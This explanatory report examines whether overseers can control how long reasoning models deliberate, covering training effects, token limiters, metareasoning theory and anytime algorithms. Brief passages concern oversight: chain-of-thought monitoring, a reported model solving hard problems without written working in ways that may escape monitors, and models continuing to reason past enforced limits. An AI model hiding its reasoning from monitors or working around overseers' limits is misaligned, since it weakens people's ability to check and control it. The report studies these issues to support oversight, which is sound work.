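# Can overseers reliably control how much a reasoning model deliberates?

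## What it means to control how much a model thinks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in 2024, and *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes them as now a standard part of new releases. The steps help most on hard problems, but they take time and money to produce. Developers, the companies that run the models, and users all try to control how much the models think.

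Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model generates one token at a time and makes a full pass through its network for each. A reasoning model's response consists of a reasoning trace, which holds the intermediate steps, and a final answer, separated by special markers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a template that instructed their model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model writes these markers itself, so the trace normally ends when the model produces the marker that closes the reasoning.

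Users of commercial models often see only the answer. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from the people who call its models but charges for those tokens as output. In a worked example on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 300 for its answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens, eleven times the number in the visible answer.

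Cost is therefore the clearest reason to control the length of the trace. Delay is another, since the answer cannot start until the trace ends. The other two reasons concern safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that severe harms probably require sophisticated reasoning, and that a model needs written text as working memory for such reasoning. If so, limiting the text might limit the harm. The second safety reason is to keep the reasoning readable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. These two aims conflict, because a shorter trace that leaves the model less room to work also leaves the monitor less to read.

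### How training lengthens the trace

The first reasoning models were not trained to think for a particular length. Guo and colleagues started from an ordinary language model and applied reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. They chose tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where software can score the responses. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the right format, not on the content or length of the reasoning.

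Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. The average response grew longer throughout, and the model began spending hundreds to thousands of tokens on checking its work, going back and trying other approaches. This probably happened because longer responses reached the right answer more often, so training that favoured right answers also favoured longer responses.

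A second cause lies in the bookkeeping. For each question, the training software samples a group of $G$ responses and gives each response $i$ an advantage $A_i$, which is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training then adjusts the model to raise a sum over all the tokens in all the responses. Leaving out a correction factor, the "token-level" version of that sum is

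$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token at position $t$. A correct response of 2,000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as a correct response of 200, so it pulls harder on the model. The "sample-level" version divides each response's total by its length:

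$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) relied on the token-level sum to start long reasoning in a trillion-parameter model. The arithmetic alone does not determine whether traces will grow or shrink, because long wrong responses also carry more weight, and they push length down. In the paper's comparison on a 104-billion-parameter model, traces grew with the token-level sum and stayed about the same length with the sample-level sum.

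Much of the added length brought little improvement. Tang and colleagues found that the model's responses kept getting longer even on easy questions it already answered correctly at the first attempt, a tendency they call "length inertia". When they raised the maximum response length in training from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average response length nearly doubled but the reward barely rose. Guo and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 more favorably, saying it uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, though they also report overthinking on easy questions. These findings are compatible, because a model can write less for easy questions than for hard ones while its responses to both get longer as training goes on.

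In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that how response length changes during training differs greatly between algorithms. They traced a collapse in length under one algorithm to a bias in its loss function. The length of a trace therefore depends partly on the problem and partly on unintended effects of the training algorithm, which can help or hinder an overseer trying to control it.

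### Who can act, and where

An overseer, here, is whoever sets the limit. There are three kinds, and each has hold of a different part of the system.

The developer can train the model to change how much it tends to deliberate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do so, including penalties for long correct responses and filters that select training samples by length. Tang and colleagues went further in their last training stage and taught one model several response modes for questions that need different depths of reasoning. The trained tendency stays with the model wherever someone runs it, but the model may depart from it on a hard or unfamiliar question.

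The deployer, who serves the model to others, controls the software that generates each token. The tool in NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* counts the tokens between the markers that open and close the model's trace, and caps how many it can generate there before the answer must begin. The serving program vLLM has a similar component, which vLLM's *thinking budget state* describes as one that "forces end tokens when budget is exceeded". These limits are enforced, because the trace ends regardless of what the model would have written next.

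The user, who calls the model, can influence its thinking only through the request. A user can write "think briefly" or name a number of tokens, but both are requested limits, which the model may or may not follow. Commercial services also offer effort settings such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation explains that the service writes the effort value into the prompt, so in at least one case the setting reaches the model as text.

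One party can set a limit that another enforces. OpenAI, for example, lets a user send a maximum number of output tokens with a request, and its servers enforce it. That maximum covers both the reasoning and the answer, so it can run out before the answer starts, in which case the user pays for the reasoning but sees no output. *ORBIT* (2026) makes a related distinction between hard token budgets, which fix an absolute number for every input, and discrete modes, which express a preference and leave the amount to the model. One person can also have several of these roles. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home is both deployer and user, and becomes a developer too if they train it further.

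### Trace length, total computation and useful thinking

"How much a model thinks" can mean the number of tokens in the trace, the total computation the model spends on the task, or the part of the thinking that improves the answer. Most controls act on the number of tokens because software can count them, but people who want a control usually care about the total computation or the thinking that improves the answer.

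Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to find the mistake in a forty-line invoice. With no limit, the model checks every line in a 2,000-token trace and then names the mistake in a 100-token answer. If the deployer caps the trace at 500 tokens, the model checks only ten lines before the software closes the trace. It then uses 1,500 tokens of its answer to check the other thirty lines and 100 more to name the mistake. The trace is three quarters shorter, but the model still generates 2,100 tokens in total.

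Real models have shown the behaviour in the invented invoice example. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing marker partway through the traces of four models. In some responses, the model kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer and later wrote a second closing marker. With one method of choosing the stopping point, this happened in about 34% of responses from QwQ-32B, averaged over five benchmarks, and in about 1% from Qwen3-14B. This report uses "displacement" to mean reasoning that a limit removes from the counted trace but that appears elsewhere. How much displacement occurs depends on the model.

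Deliberation, meaning all the computation a model spends on reaching an answer, can also happen outside a single reasoning trace. A system can divide a job among copies of a model. Raschka notes that the Ultra setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses four subagents. An agent can also open more files and run more tests. The trace itself may not consist of ordinary words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in a reserved set of symbols, which makes a token count hard to compare with a count of English text.

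Some of a model's computation leaves no text, since every pass through the network computes something whether or not the resulting token records a step. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before it. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, not the model's running time, but the increase is large, and it weakens the assumption that a model with an empty trace has done little thinking.

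The useful part of a reasoning trace can be much shorter than the whole trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a model had settled on an answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stopping the model as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates a point in the trace after which the remaining steps don't affect the output. A limit that removed only those late steps would barely reduce accuracy, so it would do almost nothing to restrict the model's capability.

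Cutting the trace earlier gives a very different result. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with thinking on and the whole response capped at 256 tokens. The trace used all 256 tokens on average, no answer followed, and accuracy was 8.4%. Two limits that remove the same number of tokens can therefore remove completely different things. Whether another step is worth taking depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the time and compute the step uses. A token count doesn't measure that value.

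### Five tests of reliable control

"Reliable" could mean several things as well. A control on deliberation is reliable in the full sense if it passes five tests:

1. The model never exceeds the limit.
2. The length it uses is close to the length the overseer requested.
3. A higher setting gives more reasoning than a lower one.
4. The limit covers the whole task, including work outside the trace.
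5. The control still works on new kinds of task and after further training.

A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. A model that always writes 300 tokens never exceeds a limit of 1,000, but it doesn't reason more on a higher setting. If a model always writes twice as many tokens as the overseer asks for, it reasons more each time the setting is raised but exceeds every limit.

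Sampling cannot establish that a model merely asked to stay within a token limit will never exceed it, because even after ten thousand responses within the limit, the next could be longer. A counter in the serving software can guarantee this by construction, at least for the tokens it counts. That guarantee may be worth little by itself. In Verma's run, every response stayed within 256 tokens, but hardly any were useful.

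Closeness needs a measure that counts shortfall as well as excess. The adherence error is

$$\frac{\text{tokens used} - \text{tokens requested}}{\text{tokens requested}}$$

so a model that writes 1,400 tokens when asked for 1,000 has an error of 0.4, and one that writes 600 has an error of −0.4. Averaging those two gives zero, which looks like perfect adherence. Anyone who reports an average should therefore drop the signs first, or show the spread. Closeness matters most to overseers who have to plan, for instance a company that has promised its customers a reply within a set time.

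A model can write reasoning traces of different lengths for the same question on different runs, so the effect of a higher effort setting has to be judged by average length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared effort levels in two models and found that average length on arithmetic hardly changed between low and high. The differences were larger on tasks that already drew long traces, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. The paper interprets the setting as an upper bound, with training largely determining how much the model writes below it. The arithmetic result is perhaps the weaker part of the evidence, because an easy sum may leave nothing for a higher setting to add, and a similar result on hard problems would be stronger evidence.

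Most limits are weakest at covering the whole task. A cap on the trace doesn't limit the answer, and a cap on each response doesn't limit the total, so an agent that makes forty calls under a limit of 1,000 tokens each may use 40,000 tokens. Effort settings cover more. Anthropic explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. But an effort setting is a request, so it doesn't guarantee a limit. Coverage is the test that matters for an overseer who wants to restrict what a model can do, and no token count can include the work done inside each pass through the network.

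Durability is the hardest to check, since it concerns tasks nobody has tried yet and training that has not happened. Either could weaken a trained habit of brevity. After shortening their model's traces, Tang and colleagues switched to the sample-level sum because they expected continued training with the token-level sum to make length grow without bound. A later developer's choice of training code can therefore unintentionally cancel a limit that an earlier developer taught. A counter in the serving software survives such changes better because it does not depend on the model's habits of length, but it does depend on the markers that open and close the trace. If further training leads a model to reason before it opens its trace or after it closes it, the counter will still run as designed but miss that reasoning.

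## When another step of thinking is worth its cost

To choose a sensible limit, an overseer needs some idea of when further thinking stops being worthwhile. AI researchers studied that question long before reasoning models existed, under the name metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. In ordinary decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of how good each possible outcome would be, weighted by how likely it is. The theory leaves out the work of finding that action, which on a hard problem can take so long that the answer comes too late to use.

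Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), split the value of a computation into the expected utility of the best action the system can identify at that point and the utility lost through the computing itself, for example because of delay. The net value of more computing is the increase in the first minus the increase in the second. A rough approximation can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis, even to someone who would prefer the complete analysis if the extra computing caused no loss.

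### The value of a computation

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the idea to a patient in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer assistant must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her distress is mild, an unnecessary ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If her lungs are failing, she could have a cardiac arrest without prompt treatment. The two choices have equal expected utility at some probability that her lungs are failing, $p^*$, and above it the ventilator is better.

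The assistant estimates that probability from a large network of medical facts, and the estimate improves as it computes. More computing can improve the decision only if it might move the estimate across $p^*$. To find the value of computing for a further time $t$, the assistant takes the utility of the best decision under each estimate it might have by then, averages these utilities, and subtracts the utility of deciding now. The average already accounts for the harm of waiting, because treatment becomes less useful with delay. The assistant should stop and act when this value is negative for every $t$.

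The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the general version, which they set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). As De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate it, the value of a computation $c$ to an agent with beliefs $b$ is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

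Here $b'$ stands for the beliefs the agent might hold after the computation, $a$ and $a'$ for the available actions, and $U$ for utility. The first term in the brackets is the expected utility of the best action under the new beliefs, and the second is the same quantity under the old beliefs. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and stop when none has a positive value. A computation that cannot change the choice of action has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it.

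In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell tested a program built on this rule in eight games of Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead. The program won six games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard search. Eight games are too few to show which program is stronger, but a sixtyfold saving at roughly equal strength shows how much of an ordinary search goes into positions that cannot affect the move.

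### A worked example

The formula above counts only the effect of the next computation, so it can make an agent stop too soon. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) studies a guessing game small enough to solve by hand. A player predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a stock will go up or down, and scores +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. Before guessing, the player may take samples, each of which points up or down. The samples and the outcome share an unknown probability of "up". The player starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every value of that probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose each sample lowers the score by 0.02.

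After $u$ samples pointing up and $d$ pointing down, the chance that the outcome is "up" is $(u+1)/(u+d+2)$. The player guesses the side with more samples. The expected reward is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, which is $|u-d|/(u+d+2)$.

| Samples for each side | Chance of guessing right | Expected reward for guessing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1–0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
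| 2–0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1–1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2–1 | 3/5 | 1/5 |

The first sample raises the expected reward from 0 to 1/3. Subtracting its cost leaves about 0.313.

The second sample agrees with the first with probability 2/3, and the expected reward becomes 1/2. With probability 1/3 it disagrees, and the expected reward drops to 0. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

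which is what the player already had. The second sample can produce a tie at worst, and in a tie the original guess is as good as the other one, so this sample alone never gives the player a reason to switch. Its benefit is zero and its cost is 0.02. A player who looks one step ahead therefore stops after one sample, with 0.313.

Now let the player look further ahead and plan to buy a third sample if the first two disagree. The third sample breaks the tie and raises the expected reward from 0 to 1/5, which is well worth 0.02. The plan as a whole earns

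$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{5}=0.4$$

It uses two samples two thirds of the time and three otherwise, an average of 7/3, so the cost is about 0.047 and the net value about 0.353.

With no limit, the best plan is to keep sampling until one side leads by two, but to accept a lead of one after thirteen samples. This plan uses about 3.1 samples on average and has a net value of about 0.366. A limit of one sample lowers the net value by 0.040 compared with a limit of three, and by 0.053 compared with no limit, which is about a seventh of the value with no limit.

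Raising the limit from one sample to two does not improve results, but raising it to three does. An overseer who tried only two might wrongly conclude that more thinking was useless.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, knew that looking one step ahead was "untenable in general", although their Othello program did well with it. Callaway and colleagues measured the loss from looking only one step ahead in the guessing game. They trained a stopping rule that also used the value of perfect information. Their rule earned 20% more on average than the one-step rule across the sample costs at which the best plan takes more than one sample.

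### Why the best stopping rule can be out of reach

If looking one step ahead is too short a view, the agent can plan the whole course of its thinking in advance. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) formulates this as a sequential decision problem. The state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state, the agent either runs one more computation, which costs $c$, or stops and takes the action that looks best. If it runs $N$ computations, its net reward is the expected utility of the chosen action minus $cN$. A solution gives the right choice in every state.

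The guessing game is easy because only two counts matter, but the problem gets harder as the number of states grows. Suppose an agent can choose among ten computations at each step, each computation has two possible results, and the agent cannot treat different histories as equivalent. After five steps, there are $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possible histories. A reasoning model chooses among far more than ten continuations and takes thousands of steps.

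An agent cannot, in general, choose its next computation by scoring each one separately and running the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues prove this with an example that has three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. The third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the known option is very poor, the agent should start by investigating the first option. If the known option is worth 1, it should start with the second. The value of thinking about one option therefore depends on what the alternatives are worth, even though the options' values are independent.

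Planning how to think also takes computation. Horvitz and colleagues warned that the overhead of calculating the value of computation could be significant, and Russell admitted that his formula for a single Othello position was "not that easy to evaluate on the fly". An agent could use more computation finding the perfect stopping point than it saved by stopping there. Still, in his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz found it valuable to use part of a system's limited resources to decide how to solve the problem.

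The practical solution is to do the metareasoning in advance. Horvitz and colleagues suggested analysing typical problems offline and storing the resulting control strategy, and Callaway and colleagues had their program learn an approximate rule from experience. Training a language model to stop at a good point likewise moves the computation for metareasoning from each question to the training run, but the learned rule is only approximate and may fit badly on questions unlike those in training.

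### Interruptible algorithms and contract algorithms

A theory of stopping matters less if the overseer can interrupt at any moment and still get a decent answer. An anytime algorithm is a procedure whose output improves gradually with computing time. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes two types. An interruptible algorithm can produce an answer whenever someone asks, though it is not given its running time in advance. A contract algorithm receives its exact running time at the start and fits its work to that limit, so stopping it early may yield nothing useful. Contract algorithms are often easier to build.

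An interruptible algorithm can serve as a contract algorithm, because the user can stop it at the agreed time. Making a contract algorithm interruptible takes extra computation. Russell and Zilberstein (1991) proposed the standard method in *Composing Real-Time Systems*. It runs the contract algorithm for 1 minute, then restarts it and runs it for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest run that has finished.

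These runs finish at 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. An interruption just before minute 31 finds the 8-minute run complete and the 16-minute run wasted, so the user gets 8 minutes' worth of thinking for nearly 31 minutes of waiting. In general, the run of length $2^k$ finishes at time $2^{k+1}-1$ and the next one at $2^{k+2}-1$. The ratio of elapsed time to useful time therefore approaches 4 but never exceeds it. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) defines this worst-case ratio, the acceleration ratio, for any schedule $X$ as

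$$\mathrm{acc}(X)=\sup_{T}\frac{T}{\ell(X,T)}$$

where $\ell(X,T)$ is the length of the longest run completed by time $T$. No schedule on a single processor does better than 4, as Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing showed in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999). A processor four times as fast would make up for the loss.

An ordinary reasoning model does not fit either description neatly. It is not working to a contract, because nobody tells it how long it has. It is not interruptible by itself either, because cutting off the trace midway usually leaves no answer, as in Verma's run. It becomes interruptible only when the software closes the trace and makes the model answer from what it has written so far.

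In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) let open-weight models finish their traces on mathematics and programming problems, then cut each trace at points between 10% and 90% of its length and made the model answer. Accuracy generally rose as the models kept more of the trace, as it should with an anytime algorithm. But after an early cut, models sometimes continued reasoning in their answers, which grew up to ten times longer than usual, so part of their accuracy came from thinking after the interruption.

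Developers can also train for interruption. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) draws a thinking budget at random during training in place of one large fixed budget, so the model practises answering from incomplete reasoning. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) writes the goal as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\,b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,b)}\big[r(q,\mathbf{t}_{:b})\big]\Big]$$

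where $q$ is a question, $b$ a budget, $\mathbf{t}_{:b}$ the first $b$ tokens of the trace, and $r$ the reward for the answer the model gives from those tokens. Training on this goal rewards good answers at every budget and not only at full length. In this formula the trace can depend on $b$, so a model that knows its budget can plan for it, as a contract algorithm does.

The difference affects how many extra tokens are used when an overseer decides to allow more reasoning. If a model's reasoning gives a useful answer wherever it is stopped, the overseer can allow 1,000 tokens, look at the answer, and then let the same trace continue. This is the token-saving strategy considered in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*. If the model plans its reasoning around a stated budget, a larger budget may mean starting again, and an overseer who keeps doubling it could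 use up to four times as many tokens as the smallest sufficient budget.

### Setting a quantity or setting a price

So far, the agent doing the thinking has also borne its cost. When an overseer delegates the thinking to a model, the model bears no cost unless someone imposes one. The overseer can cap the thinking, for example at 1,000 tokens, or the developer can train the model with a penalty for each token it uses. The framework of Hay and colleagues includes both, with a cost $c$ for each computation and an optional deadline or budget.

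In the guessing game, switching from the one-sample plan to the three-sample plan raises the expected reward by 1/15 and the average number of samples drawn by 4/3. The extra samples are therefore worth taking when the penalty per sample is below 0.05. An overseer who wants the player to stop after one sample can either limit the player to one or set a penalty of 0.06 per sample.

If the stakes are ten times higher, so that a right guess earns +10 and a wrong one −10, the extra samples are worth buying at any price below 0.50. The player therefore buys them at 0.06, but a limit of one still forbids them. If the true cost of a sample is 0.02, imposing the limit now loses at least 0.64. A price lets the player think more when more is at stake, without the overseer having to know in advance which questions those are.

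In return, the overseer gives up control of the maximum. Hay and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the probability of "up" is known to be either 1/3 or 2/3. If samples are cheap enough, the best policy continues whenever the two sides are within one sample of each other, and they can stay that close for any number of samples. Very long runs are very unlikely, but no finite number is an upper bound. The theory does bound the average. The expected number of computations under the best policy cannot exceed

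$$\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{c}$$

In the original game, a player who knew the true probability of "up" would earn 0.5 on average, so if each sample reduces the payoff by 0.02, the bound is 25 samples, while the best plan uses about three. A guarantee about the average may be enough for an overseer with a fixed amount of money or time for thousands of questions, but it doesn't help when a single reply must arrive by a deadline.

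The effect of a price also depends on the model's judgement. A model that misjudges how much the next thousand tokens will help will think too much or too little at any price, whereas a limit holds even when the model's judgement is bad. Prices are therefore better for saving money, and limits are better when the overseer has no reason to trust the model's assessment.

As $c$ approaches zero, the bound on the average grows without limit. Training that rewards only correct answers sets $c$ to zero, because a model that solves a problem in 20,000 tokens gets the same reward as one that solves it in 500. Such training favours another step whenever that step has any chance of improving the answer, and only the maximum response length limits it. This theory would predict the growth in trace length that Guo and colleagues and Tang and colleagues observed. Even when $c$ is zero, however, a model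 need not go on for ever. Once its answer cannot improve, more tokens don't change the reward, and in some cases longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so training favours stopping.

### Training a model on the value of computation

De Sabbata and colleagues tried to build the right price into training. They score a chain of reasoning $z$, written in answer to a question $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, by

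$$\mathcal{R}(x,y,z)=\big[\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\gamma\, l(z)$$

The bracket measures how much more likely the model considers the correct answer when the reasoning precedes it. The last term subtracts $\gamma$ for each token of reasoning, where $l(z)$ is the number of tokens. Reasoning that does not make the correct answer more likely gains no reward and is still penalized for its length.

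The researchers started with two small Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model generated four chains of reasoning for every training question. The researchers discarded the chains that scored below the average for that question, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process five times. The questions covered grade-school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction. For comparison, they used STaR, an established method that trains a model on its own correct solutions without penalizing length.

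The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 171 tokens per question, against 223 with STaR, and scored 50.1 on accuracy, against 47.4. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 146 tokens, against 215, and scored 63.5, against 61.9. The length penalty therefore cut token use by 23% and 32% without reducing accuracy.

De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned which questions needed more reasoning, since a uniform cut could have produced the same reduction. They called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model wrote 50% less on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% less under STaR, which is what a penalty on reasoning length should achieve. For the larger model, the two figures were almost identical, at 36.0% and 35.9%. It learned to write less on all questions but got no better at distinguishing those that needed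 reasoning.

On MMLU-CF, a harder variant of MMLU not used in training, the smaller model again used fewer tokens at similar accuracy. The larger one used 28% fewer tokens, but its score fell from 40.2 to 36.4. The margins of error overlap, so the fall may be noise, but it could also mean that the model learned from its training tasks to reason less than MMLU-CF requires.

The method departs from the theory in two important ways. First, in the theory the agent estimates the value of computation before it thinks, whereas this reward uses the correct answer to judge a whole chain after the fact, and the model has to learn from those judgments when to stop. Second, the researchers chose $\gamma$ to put gains and costs on a similar scale, so it does not represent the actual cost of a token. The chains were also only a few hundred tokens long. It is still unknown whether the approach would work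 as well on traces of tens of thousands of tokens, or for an agent whose tool use also has a cost.

### Do models persist for too long?

If training gives models little reason to stop, they might keep going on problems where a person would give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) looks for this in existing data. It compares thousands of human attempts with the traces of six open-weight reasoning models on three kinds of problem: visual puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid (H-ARC), intuitive judgements about short physical and social stories (INTUIT), and questions about relations between things (Cortes). It measures effort in time for people and in tokens for models.

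On the visual puzzles, models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five of the models, so they respond to difficulty to some extent. Wang then compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The figures below are differences in log duration, successful minus failed, after controlling for the problem.

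| Task | Problems | Human attempts | People alone | Models alone | Models minus people, joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 400 | 4,091 | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | 144 | 1,536 | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | 86 | 20,052 | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On H-ARC, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The differences went in the same directions on INTUIT, though the human difference there could be chance. The Cortes results are harder to interpret. Successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed them separately, and the large difference appears only in the joint analysis, where each model contributed just five to eight wrong answers.

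The human data don't fully fit the contrast in the title. Among failed human attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Some people gave up early, and others worked hard and still failed. The model comparison is also limited because each model answered each problem only once. The pooled figures therefore compare different models on the same problem, rather than a model's good attempts with its own bad ones.

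Long failed runs also don't prove that a model is stopping at the wrong point. A player who follows the best plan in the guessing game is right 75% of the time after stopping at two samples, but only 53% of the time after stopping at thirteen. Runs are long when the evidence stays evenly divided, so they fail more often even though every sample was worth taking. Wang controls for the problem, which removes part of this effect, but one puzzle may be much harder for one model than for another.

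Wang offers two explanations within the theory. A model may keep reasoning because training left it overestimating what the next step will achieve. Or training may have rewarded features of long responses for their own sake, so continuing has value under that objective even when it won't improve the answer. The text of the failed traces fits either explanation. At equal length, failed traces on H-ARC contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm", and those on Cortes contained more repetition.

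To find out whether the extra tokens are worthwhile, Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem repeatedly with randomly assigned token budgets, and getting the final answer the same way each time. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the long failures come from a policy of thinking longer that helps on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the overseer could cut them off at that point and lose very little accuracy.

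## Enforced limits: ending the reasoning at a set length

A deployer can end a reasoning trace at any point because the serving software, not the model, selects each token. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The software can end the trace by changing the scores.

### How a limiter works

The deployer first tells the serving program which markers open and close the reasoning. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains that the program then counts tokens from the opening marker. If the model closes its trace before the limit, the program does not intervene. Otherwise the program forces the closing marker, and the model goes on to its answer.

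Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, describe the forcing step in a limiter they built. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Once the count reaches the limit, the software sets the score of every token except the closing marker to $-\infty$. Because $e^{-\infty}=0$, the closing marker then has probability 1, however unlikely it was before.

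A forced ending can cut the reasoning off mid-sentence. To make the cutoff less abrupt, vLLM lets deployers insert a phrase before the marker that ends the reasoning, such as "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." NVIDIA's limiter allows up to 10% more tokens by default so that the model can finish its sentence, so a limit of 1,000 can become 1,100.

The counter also has to start in the right place. The prompt for the model that Oladri and colleagues tested already contains the opening marker, so a counter triggered by the model writing that marker would never have started. They instead counted from the first token the model generated.

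The limit on the trace must be smaller than the limit on the total output to leave room for an answer. If the total limit is $M$ tokens, the trace limit is $B$, and the forced closing text takes $e$, the answer can use at least $M-B-e$ tokens. One of NVIDIA's sample requests sets a total limit of 512 tokens and a trace limit of 128, which leaves about 380 for the answer, or about 370 if the model uses the extra 10%. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) instead gives the answer a separate limit of 1,024 tokens.

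Researchers call this intervention budget forcing. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, and others soon adopted it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a version that needs no special counter. The researchers call the model with a maximum length. If it is still reasoning at that limit, they add the marker that closes the reasoning and the words "Final Answer:", then call it again. *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing, uses the same two-stage method with a message that time is up. The term budget forcing also covers using software to prevent a trace from ending.

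### What the model knows about its limit

The model usually has no information about an enforced limit until the trace ends. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models on images and video, the budgets are different cutoff points in the same trace. *ThinkJev* (2026) saves computation by generating one long trace and asking for an answer from copies cut at 128 tokens, 256, 512 and so on. This works because, with the same random seed, the model writes the same tokens up to any limit. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the traces of Qwen3-14B to between 10% and 60% of their full length and found that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as more of the trace was kept.

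This means that such experiments need little compute, but also that the model cannot plan: it will use its first 500 tokens the same way whether it has 500 or 5,000. In the terms of the previous section, the limiter makes the model interruptible without giving it a contract. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) went partway towards a contract. They warned models that the words "Time's Up!" would interrupt them and that they should then state their answer, but did not tell them when this would happen. Across 30 models, the best model size and the best style of prompt both changed with the budget, so the model that performs best without a limit may be the wrong choice under a tight one.

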